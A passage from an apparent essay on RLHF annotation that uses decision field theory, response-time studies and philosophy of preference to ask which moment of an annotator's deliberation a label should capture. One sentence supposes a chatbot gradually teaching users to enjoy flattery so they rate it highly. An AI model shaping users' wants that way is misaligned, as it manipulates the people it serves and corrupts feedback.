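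0.7 × (0.65 − 0.35) × 1.0 − 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.20) × 0.004 = 0.21

towards A. On the logit scale this is a lead of about 0.42, seven times the original one. If the slow annotators chose B because they had noticed an error, the method has nearly ignored the people who found it.

Yet the estimate could be reasonable if nobody changed their mind. The same labels could come from a minority who strongly prefer A and decide quickly, and a larger group who slightly prefer B and take longer. Giving the quick choices more weight would then reflect how strong people's preferences are.

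A developer can't tell which explanation is right from response times with only one label per person. It would help to have the same annotators judge the pair under both a short and a long time limit. If they have different tastes, most people with strong preferences should give the same answer both times, and people with weaker preferences should answer more consistently when they have more time. If deliberation reverses the preference, many of those who chose A quickly should choose B when they have longer. Fitting the second pattern requires a model whose drift can change.

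## Fitting a deliberation model to recorded choices

Decision field theory can represent an annotator whose preference reverses during deliberation, but an ordinary preference dataset contains too little information to fit it. A single label doesn't show how much the choice depended on what the annotator valued, what they attended to, or how long they thought. In travel research, where people choose between options with a listed price and journey time, the theory often predicts choices better than a logit model, but usually only modestly. Better prediction also doesn't show that anyone's preference shifted.

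### One probability, many explanations

Suppose two annotators hold the same opinions about a pair of responses and forget nothing as they deliberate. For both, each step spent on style moves their preference toward A by 0.15, each step spent on accuracy moves it toward B by 0.10, and every step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The first annotator alternates between style and accuracy. The second thinks about style for 10 steps and about accuracy from then on, as in the earlier example.

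| Deadline (steps) | Alternating annotator chooses A | Style-first annotator chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 94% |
| 20 | 65% | 65% |
| 40 | 70% | 21% |

By step 20, both annotators have spent 10 steps on each attribute, so their average preference states are equal. A developer who collected every label at that deadline would see A win 65% of the time for both annotators, and a logit gap of 0.6 would fit perfectly. The developer would need labels from another deadline to see that the second annotator is moving towards B.

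Even with several deadlines, recorded choices don't determine every parameter. In the example of the clear answer and the accurate answer, A was clearer by 2, B was more accurate by 3, and the annotator attended to clarity 70% of the time. A second annotator with the same memory, who divides attention evenly and sees A as clearer by 3.9 and B as more accurate by 2.5, would make almost the same choices at every deadline after the first few steps. When memory is the same, the probability of choosing A at a given deadline depends only on A's average advantage divided by its standard deviation, which is about 0.22 for both annotators.

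Other pairs could help separate values from attention, but only if the developer knows how those pairs differ in clarity and accuracy. Even then, forgetting can't be distinguished mathematically from a preference that builds up more slowly, as Hancock (2019) notes in a doctoral thesis on the theory.

### Learning the theory from final choices

Rahgooy, Venable and Busemeyer, in *Learning preferences in an accumulation-to-threshold model of decision making*, tried to recover the theory's parameters with a recurrent neural network. The network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward, so each pass through it can represent one step of deliberation. Its weights are the theory's parameters, including the value matrix and the attention probabilities.

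The training data contain final choices but not the sequence of attention behind each one, so the program simulates deliberations and compares their outcomes with the recorded choices. If six in ten simulated deliberations end in the first option but the person chose it only three times in ten, the program reassigns the three of those six that favoured it least to other options. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the reassigned outcomes more likely.

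Rahgooy and colleagues tested the method on simulated decision-makers that followed decision field theory exactly. Each chose from sets of three options drawn from a pool of 5 to 10. They gave the method the threshold for each set and the feedback matrix parameters, neither of which an annotation dataset would contain.

When the method had to learn only the values, its predicted choice shares were very close to the true ones, with an average distance of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.10 to 0.17 for a more conventional method based on maximum likelihood. But the new method put 22% to 31% of the pairs of options in the wrong order on a given attribute. Rahgooy and colleagues describe this as very close to the original rankings, which seems generous, since random guessing would get about half of the pairs wrong.

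When the values were known, the method estimated attention with errors of about one percentage point. When it had to learn both together, it predicted choices just as well, but its attention estimates were typically off by about 25 percentage points. The conventional method predicted choices less accurately but estimated attention more accurately. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a fitted model correctly describes how someone deliberated.

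*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) uses decision field theory to balance a goal against constraints. A simulated agent crosses a grid where some squares and moves carry hidden penalties, which the method infers from demonstrations. At each square, the agent uses decision field theory to choose a move, with its attention switching between reaching the goal and avoiding penalties. Across 100 random grids, this agent took shorter routes and violated fewer constraints than one that used a weighted average of the two considerations. Despite the title, an optimal algorithm produced all the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trade-offs resemble human ones.

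A proof in the same paper is more relevant to reward models. Glazier and colleagues show that decision field theory can reproduce any set of choice probabilities if it has as many attributes as options. In this construction, each option has an attribute on which it alone scores well, the attention to that attribute equals the desired choice probability, and deliberation stops after one step. A model that learns its own attributes could therefore match any choice shares without capturing anything about how people deliberated.

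### Comparisons with logit in travel choices

*Decision field theory: Improvements to current methodology and comparisons with standard choice modelling techniques* (Hancock, Hess and Choudhury, 2018) compares the two kinds of model on people's travel choices from two surveys. In one, 389 Swiss rail users each made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, frequency of service and number of changes. In the other, 368 British commuters each made ten choices among three trips.

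They fitted the models to a random 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times. Decision field theory did better than logit every time. On the Swiss test data, the probabilities it assigned to the options people chose had a geometric mean of 65%, compared with 63% for logit. On the British data, the figures were 39% and 36%, where guessing would give 33%.

The Swiss data are closer to annotation because people chose between two options. Deliberation time contributed almost nothing to the fit in these data. Hancock, Hess and Choudhury compared a version of the model that estimated the number of deliberation steps with one that assumed infinitely many, using log-likelihood to measure fit. Log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities the model gave to the actual choices, and values closer to zero are better. Estimating the number of steps improved the log-likelihood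 by only 0.03, from −1,595.88 to −1,595.85.

The logit model scored −1,667.97, 72 points below decision field theory. Adding square-root terms for cost and time to the logit model narrowed the gap by 52 points, so much of the original gap may have come from that model's assumption that each extra franc or minute matters equally. Decision field theory's score also depended on how the researchers scaled the attributes, and one common method lowered it to −1,640.

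Deliberation time mattered more in the British data, where estimating the number of steps improved the log-likelihood by 77 points. Allowing tastes to vary across commuters mattered far more, improving the basic logit model's log-likelihood by 537 points. Decision field theory's log-likelihood was 123 points higher than logit's when everyone had the same parameters, but only 45 points higher when both models allowed for differences between people. A developer who wants better predictions might gain more from modelling differences between annotators than from modelling deliberation.

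These comparisons also can't test for the reversals described earlier. In the fitted version, what a person attends to at one step doesn't depend on what they attended to before. With two options and a neutral start, the average preference never changes direction. A better fit could come from the way the theory handles noise or similar options.

Another reason for caution is that an accumulator model can beat logit without shifting attention between attributes. In *An accumulation of preference*, Hancock, Hess and colleagues (2021) compared logit with decision field theory and the multi-attribute linear ballistic accumulator. In this last model, preference for each option starts at a random level and rises at a constant rate set at the outset, and attention never moves between attributes during a choice. Both models predicted held-out choices better than logit, including in data on journeys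 people had actually made.

For consumer products, the advantage is less consistent. According to Hancock, Hess and Choudhury, Berkowitsch and colleagues found in 2014 that decision field theory predicted ordinary product choices about as well as logit and probit. It did better when choice sets were designed to produce context effects, but those effects require at least three options.

### What response times added

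In a thesis, Hancock let the number of deliberation steps depend on response time to test whether this improved the model's fit. The log-likelihood improved by 9 points for 15,546 choices between car routes, 41 points for 2,334 choices about tree-planting programmes and 13 points for 1,430 choices of accommodation.

A logit model can also use response time if its scale parameter, which multiplies every utility gap, depends on it. This brought logit within 7 points of decision field theory on accommodation and within 17 on tree planting. Hancock concludes that the number of deliberation steps has much the same effect as the scale parameter.

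The route data were an exception, with decision field theory giving the chosen route a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for logit. Response times did little to narrow the gap. This may be because noise in decision field theory comes partly from switching attention between time and cost, so it grows with the size of the trade-off. Standard logit has the same noise whether a faster route saves one minute for one krona or twenty minutes for twenty kronor. If so, a logit model with variable noise might close much of the gap.

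Hancock also found that people who were slower on average chose more consistently than faster people, but within one person, quick choices were often the more consistent ones. In *An integrated choice and response time decision field theory model*, Hancock, Hess and colleagues describe the same contrast across three datasets and advise caution in interpreting accumulator models.

Hancock takes the result within individuals as evidence against the idea that preferences accumulate. But a threshold model can produce both patterns, because choices become more consistent with either a higher threshold, which slows them, or a larger drift, which speeds them up. The findings are clearer evidence against treating every extra second as extra deliberation.

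### From train tickets to free text

Travel surveys make fitting easier because they list the attributes. Every participant sees the same price and journey time, and a researcher can usually assume that people prefer lower values of both. The researcher then has to estimate only how much each attribute matters and how choices unfold over time.

The 2018 version of decision field theory required researchers to know in advance whether people wanted more or less of each attribute. When Hancock, Hess and Choudhury entered cost as if higher prices were better, the estimated attention to cost fell to almost zero. Hancock and colleagues later added coefficients that allow the direction of each preference to be estimated from the data.

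With free text, a model must first identify the attributes. Two responses may differ in accuracy, tone, structure and length, and these differences often overlap. Some annotators like a long answer because it is thorough, while others dislike it because it wastes their time. A neural network that learns the attributes and the attention at once faces the problem that Rahgooy and colleagues found in their simulations, but with the values, the threshold and even the number of attributes unknown.

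Developers could make the task easier by asking a separate group of annotators to rate each response for accuracy, clarity and tone. These ratings would serve the same purpose as the listed cost and time. Using different people matters because someone who has just chosen A might raise its accuracy rating to match. The ratings would still miss anything outside those three categories, such as a joke that one annotator finds charming and another finds irritating.

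Computing time is probably a smaller obstacle. Although decision field theory took up to 200 times as long to fit as logit in the 2018 study, most of a reward model's computation goes into processing the text, and the formula for two options at a fixed deadline is simple.

### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

A developer who only wants to know what annotators would choose with more time may not need a full model of deliberation. They could collect many quick labels and a few slow ones, then train a model to predict the slow labels. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, who made rough numerical estimates or judged whether political statements were true. They tested several standard algorithms but concluded that their dataset had serious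 limitations and that a good test would need further work.

The idea fits reward modelling if quick and slow labels differ in a predictable way. Suppose, for example, that extra time consistently reduces the appeal of polished but inaccurate answers. A reward model that takes the deadline as an input could learn this correction from a modest number of slow labels, then apply it to similar pairs that have only quick labels. It could still use the logit rule at each deadline. The method would fail if annotators changed their minds for reasons that had little to do with the text, because the model could not then use the quick labels to predict which slow labels would differ.

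### A dataset that could tell the accounts apart

The earlier test with random time limits is more informative if annotators judge each pair twice. They read both responses in full while the interface logs their reading, then choose after either 15 or 60 seconds. A week later they judge the same pair again with a new random deadline. Some annotators will give one quick and one slow label, and others will give two labels at the same deadline. The rate at which the second group's labels differ measures ordinary inconsistency.

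The first labels are the cleanest test of what extra time does, because people tend to repeat their earlier choices. Hancock, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *An adapted decision field theory model for capturing the impact of experiences*, asked 71 people to choose a way to travel, experience it in virtual reality and then choose again from the same options. Adding one parameter for sticking with the first choice improved the log-likelihood of the second choices from −598 to −381. Accounting for how stressful the experience had been improved it by only about 9 more points. Waiting a week between labels should weaken the tendency to repeat choices in annotation, but might not remove it.

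If A wins 65% of the quick labels for a pair, the accounts make different predictions about the other labels. The predictions in the table are for annotators who are all alike and don't remember their first answers. The last row is for a different pair, on which annotators guess at random.

| Account | A wins, quick | A wins, slow | Two quick labels agree | Quick and slow labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
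| Fixed utility and fixed noise | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Constant drift | 65% | 78% | 55% | 58% |
| Reversal | 65% | 20% | 55% | 41% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is useful even when annotators have different tastes. If someone chooses A with probability p when quick and q when slow, their two labels agree with probability

1/2 + 2 × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

If more time only strengthens a person's existing preference, p and q are on the same side of 1/2, so the product can't be negative, and average agreement across any mixture of such people is at least 50%. Agreement clearly below 50% would mean that some individuals had changed direction, which a change in the group's majority can't establish. Sticking with an earlier answer would raise agreement, so it could hide a reversal but not falsely suggest one. If some people deliberately varied their answers,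 agreement across deadlines would fall, but so would agreement between two labels at the same deadline.

The reading logs would help explain any reversal. If annotators went back to a paragraph with an error before switching, they probably found or reconsidered a fact. If they switched without returning to the text, they may have given more weight to something they already knew. The logs would also show which annotators scrolled to the end without reading.

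The extra labels would cost much more per pair than ordinary annotation, but developers would need them for only a sample. They could screen 200 pairs with 15 quick and 15 slow labels each, enough to detect a change as large as the one from 65% to 20%. About 10 pairs would look different by chance even if time had no effect, so the most promising 20 would need fresh annotators. Distinguishing 41% agreement from 50% would take about 240 people per pair, each giving one quick and one slow label. Another 240 people per pair would judge it twice at the same deadline.

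That makes 25,200 labels. If each label takes just over two minutes of reading and 15 or 60 seconds of deciding, the work would take about 1,200 hours and cost about $36,000 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. Lambert's figure for a smaller annotation contract is about $500,000. Smaller reversals would cost more to find, because agreement would be closer to 50%.

Developers could test whether decision field theory should replace the logit rule by adding a third deadline and leaving its labels out of training. A logit model with a separate scale for each deadline can make preferences stronger or weaker over time but can't reverse them. A logit model with separate scores for each deadline can fit reversals but has no principled way to predict choices at a deadline that wasn't in its training data. A version of decision field theory in which attention follows an order could make that prediction.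 Its extra complexity would be justified if the prediction were more accurate than simple interpolation between the logit scores.

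## Which moment's preference should count

A label can match what an annotator preferred when they clicked and still be the wrong label to train on, if the developer wanted to know what the annotator would prefer at some other time. The argument that snapshot comparisons misrecord preferences has three premises:

1. A label records the annotator's preference state at the moment they stopped deliberating.
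2. That state would have changed with more deliberation.
3. The later state is the one that the developer wanted the comparison to capture.

If all three premises are true, the label misrecords the preference. The first two are empirical, and neither holds for every label. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators may have no stable preference to record. Time and the order of information can shift preferences, but the majority choice often stays the same.

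The third premise is normative, so no experiment on timing can establish it. Suppose an annotator favours A after ten seconds and B after two minutes. Someone who trusts considered judgments will say the quick label was wrong, but someone who trusts first reactions can accept the same evidence and say the annotator talked themselves out of a good choice. The premise also has to specify which later moment counts, since the annotator might favour A again after ten minutes.

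### Four moments and three cases

A developer could aim for the annotator's first impression, their preference when they choose to stop deliberating, or the preference that more thought would no longer change. The developer could also aim for the annotator's verdict after living with the result, for example after following advice or rereading a poem a month later.

Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take and gets two responses, a fluent one with the wrong dose and a clumsy one with the correct dose. Annotators will probably prefer the fluent one at first, and still prefer it when they choose to stop deliberating, unless they have checked the dose by then. Full deliberation helps annotators who don't know the correct dose only if it includes looking it up. Even a judgment made after living with the result is unreliable, since a person who takes slightly too much may recover anyway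 and remember the answer as a good one. The correct dose doesn't depend on anyone's preference, so a later judgment deserves more weight here only because it is more likely to be correct.

When someone compares two poems, a later reaction doesn't correct an earlier one, so which reaction should count depends on what the poem is for. For a poem in a birthday card, the recipient's first impression counts, but someone choosing a poem to learn by heart should care more about how it seems after a month. The preference reached after full deliberation should count for less, because few people analyse a poem until their opinion stops changing.

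Keswani and colleagues asked their participants to decide which patient should receive a kidney, which is a contested moral question. If one response favours the younger patient and the other favours the one who has waited longer, an annotator's first impression could depend on which fact they read first. People generally expect moral views to rest on reasons, so the preference reached after full deliberation has its strongest claim to count here, although careful people may still disagree. A verdict after living with the result is hardly available, because annotators don't live with the outcome of a hypothetical case, and in a real one the two patients would probably give opposite verdicts. Keswani and colleagues also note that their participants were laypeople and that medical professionals might decide differently, so it matters who deliberates as well as for how long.

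In all three cases, counting the preference an annotator holds when they choose to stop respects their decision that they have thought enough. This advantage is weaker if they stopped because they had a quota to fill.

### What the annotator is there to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority of their own. Coyne doesn't discuss how long annotators should deliberate, but each role gives a developer a reason to count the preference from a different moment.

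Annotators who extend the designers' judgments try to answer as the designers would, so designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. Coyne's main example is the work of Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They also used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. In this role, the best moment to record an annotator's preference is when it most closely matches the designers' views. A developer could find that moment by having the designers label a sample without time pressure, then testing how well annotators match those labels under several time limits. More time might worsen the match if annotators start by estimating what the designers want but later turn to their own taste. Coyne recommends this role for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited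 or neutral, partly because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk.

If annotators provide evidence about a fact, the best time to record their preference is when they are most likely to be right, usually after they have checked. Coyne notes that a majority vote can be defensible here because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the theorem says, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer. The effect reverses if a hidden error makes each voter more likely to be wrong. Suppose annotators who answer quickly pick the correct dose only 40% of the time. A majority of nine would pick it just 27% of the time. If checking raises their accuracy to 70%, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time.

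Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether people find certain song lyrics offensive. If a developer wants to know how users will react when they see the lyrics, first impressions are the right thing to measure, because an annotator who reflects for ten minutes becomes less like an ordinary user. To learn the community's considered standards, the developer would need slower judgments.

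When annotators have authority, their judgments give designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", which must be selected randomly or representatively to have any claim to authority, and recommends this role for political controversies. It also seems to suit the kidney question. In this role, the preference annotators hold when they choose to stop deliberating has a special status, because a developer who overrules their vote on the theory that they would have changed their minds is not treating them as an authority. But legislators normally hear the arguments before they vote, so the developer should offer annotators the relevant information and enough time to consider it.

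Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for different qualities, and the same reasoning supports different time limits. An annotator could react to a response's tone immediately and judge its accuracy after looking things up. A single overall preference mixes these two judgments. Coyne also points out that instructions often leave the annotator's role unclear. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without making clear whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Annotators who don't know which standard to apply can't easily tell when they have thought enough.

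### When giving reasons makes choices worse

The third premise is harder to defend if more deliberation sometimes fails to improve a preference. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). They asked 49 college students to rate strawberry jams and compared the ratings with those of experts. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while a control group wrote about why they had chosen their major. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives the correlation with the experts' ranking as 0.55 for the control group and 0.11 for the students who gave reasons for their jam preferences.

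In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike. In decision field theory, analysing reasons would change the attention weights, and rating many attributes would reduce valence.

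Wilson and Schooler's own group later acknowledged that agreement with experts is a strange test of whether someone has chosen the right jam, since a person who likes a jam that the experts don't has not made an error. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore measured how people later felt about their choices. They showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a captioned photograph of a cat. Half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the control group wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to take home.

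In the control group, 20 of 21 students (95%) chose a poster of a painting, compared with 14 of 22 (64%) who had given reasons. An average of 25 days later, researchers reached 40 of the students by phone and asked whether they had hung the poster, planned to keep it and still liked it. The two groups had rated their chosen posters about equally before taking them home, but the control group was now more satisfied, averaging 0.26 on a standardised measure, compared with −0.26 for those who had given reasons. Wilson and colleagues infer that giving reasons temporarily changed what people paid attention to, and that their usual way of judging pictures then returned.

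This is the closest evidence for the poem case, and it counts against using analysis to find out what someone will like living with. But neither experiment shows that longer deliberation is harmful, because the control groups also spent time writing, about something else. The MIT Press Reader describes a further weakness in the jam study. Most participants gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so they may have relied on blurred memories. In an early version, five participants wrote their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to support a conclusion.

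Later studies suggest that the effect depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. Leisti and Häkkinen (2017), in *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning*, used a task much closer to annotation. Participants compared pairs of photographs with small differences in blur, noise, colour or brightness, and explained their choices in some blocks but not in others. The study measured stability by how rarely someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Explaining gave no benefit when the task was completely new, but it helped preferences become stable as people gained experience. This doesn't show that the preferences were better, since a person can follow a poor rule consistently.

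Leisti and Häkkinen think that explaining helped because the differences between the photographs were few and easy to put into words, unlike those between works of art. They also describe a proposal by Dijkstra and colleagues (2013) that explaining harms people who have experience of something but lack the words for it, and helps people who have the words but little experience. Many readers of poetry are probably in the first group, and a newly qualified doctor checking a dose may be in the second. Whether giving reasons helps with the kidney question is hard to judge, because there is no agreed measure of the better answer. The written justifications that NVIDIA required for HelpSteer3 could therefore improve labels about accuracy while making labels about taste worse.

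None of this means annotators should avoid thinking. A separate theory holds that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after conscious thought, but several teams have failed to replicate its main result. The MIT Press Reader describes a test with almost 400 participants in which about 60% chose the best option regardless of whether or how long they deliberated.

### When it makes sense to stop early

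Even if more thought would improve a choice, the improvement may not be worth the time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses this idea as resource rationality, which treats much apparently irrational behaviour as a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, doubling the threshold made choices more consistent but more than tripled the average decision time, which would not be worthwhile for a choice between two similar recipes.

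An annotator and a developer can have different reasons to stop deliberating. The annotator does the extra thinking but gets almost none of the benefit. The developer will use the label to train a model that may answer the same kind of question for millions of people. An annotator can therefore reasonably stop before checking a dose in a response, even when it would be a mistake for the developer to rely on the label.

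Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow for mistakes when inferring what people want and give more weight to decisions people made after longer deliberation. On this approach, a person's preferences correspond to how they would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed, so the point where someone stops deliberating isn't the target here either. Resource rationality therefore explains why a quick label can be reasonable without implying that it is the right one to train on.

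### What a better-informed person would prefer

The philosophical case for considered judgment starts from the fact that people usually want things because of what they believe about them. An annotator who picks a response with the wrong dose because it sounds authoritative presumably wanted the user to get the right one. Telling the annotator about the error changes their choice but not their aim, so the new choice better reflects what they wanted. On this view, the preference that counts is the one a person would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them properly.

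Ideal observer theories extend this idea by defining what is right as what a fully informed, impartial observer would approve of. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for AI, extends it to what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider such principles too abstract to put into practice directly. A developer can't observe what an annotator would want under ideal conditions, and can only give the annotator more facts and time and see what they choose.

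*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tries to put this into practice by having a language model lead users through a dialogue about their values before a system learns from their answers. It argues that people form preferences by reflecting, and cites consumer research in which people's stated preferences became more stable after they were prompted to consider trade-offs. This approach could help with the kidney question, since someone may never have considered how to weigh age against waiting time. But asking about trade-offs also directs people's attention, as asking for reasons did in the jam experiment. The answers might be stable because everyone was led through the same line of questioning.

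A more basic objection is that deliberation may have no single end point. In the earlier example of a leaky preference state, the annotator's preference kept fluctuating even with unlimited time. A preference could also settle in more than one place. Suppose an annotator keeps 90% of their preference state at each step, then adds 1 if they think of a point in favour of A and subtracts 1 if they think of a point in favour of B. The basic version of decision field theory assumes that attention doesn't depend on the current preference. If instead 80% of the points that come to mind support whichever side the annotator already favours, their state will hover around 6 or −6, depending largely on their first few thoughts, and will rarely cross from one to the other. Two annotators with identical values could deliberate about the kidney question for hours and reach opposite conclusions without either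 having stopped too soon.

Values can change too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that someone might practise an art form to learn to appreciate it, or adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later preference is not better informed in the way a corrected belief is. This is a particular problem when people judge a result after living with it, because the result may have changed what they value. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if developers judge a system only by whether it satisfies people's expressed preferences, they can't tell whether it respects those people or has shaped what they want. For example, if a chatbot gradually taught its users to enjoy flattery, they would rate it highly after a year.

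Deliberation may not settle some choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good, and more thought would not necessarily produce a preference.

### Preferences as the target and as evidence

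Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences from any moment should be the target. A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reason for the ranking, so a model that learns it may extend it to new cases in ways the person would reject. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty and health, which developers overlook when they treat preferences as basic. A person's preferences can also conflict across contexts or be ones that nobody should act on.

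Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, who respects a person's values, refuses to help that person hurt others, and doesn't claim to know which option is best when a choice is truly hard.

A defender of RLHF can reply that comparisons are useful evidence even if preferences are not the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree. They observe that annotators usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and that their preferences "merely serve as data" from which a model can learn the standard. They also accept reward models for narrow tasks in which people will trade one value against another. They object more to the claim that RLHF aligns a system with human preferences than to collecting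 comparisons.

If comparisons are evidence, the third premise needs rewriting, because the developer is no longer trying to capture a preference state. The label favoring the wrong dose is mistaken because the dose is wrong, even if the annotator wouldn't have noticed the error after a week of thought. For the poems, the standard may be what a particular user enjoys, in which case an annotator's preference is weak evidence no matter when they express it.

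The wording of the question can matter as much as the timing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most saying yes. Their answers may be good evidence about enjoyment, but they don't do much to show whether the model should write such stories. Giving people more time to answer the same question would not help much.

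Treating comparisons as evidence also means working out how reliable they are. Response times are an unreliable measure of deliberation, so they are a poor basis for giving more weight to comparisons made after longer deliberation. A developer would learn more by randomly assigning different time limits and checking which labels best match a known standard, such as a pharmacist's answer about the dose.

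The kidney question has no such check, because any standard for it has to come from people's judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, but those people might also favour one standard at the start of a discussion and another at the end, so the developer would still have to decide which moment counts. The problem is easier to manage in a negotiation, because a group can hear objections, record its reasons and reopen a decision later, while an annotator who sees a pair once and clicks can't do any of these.
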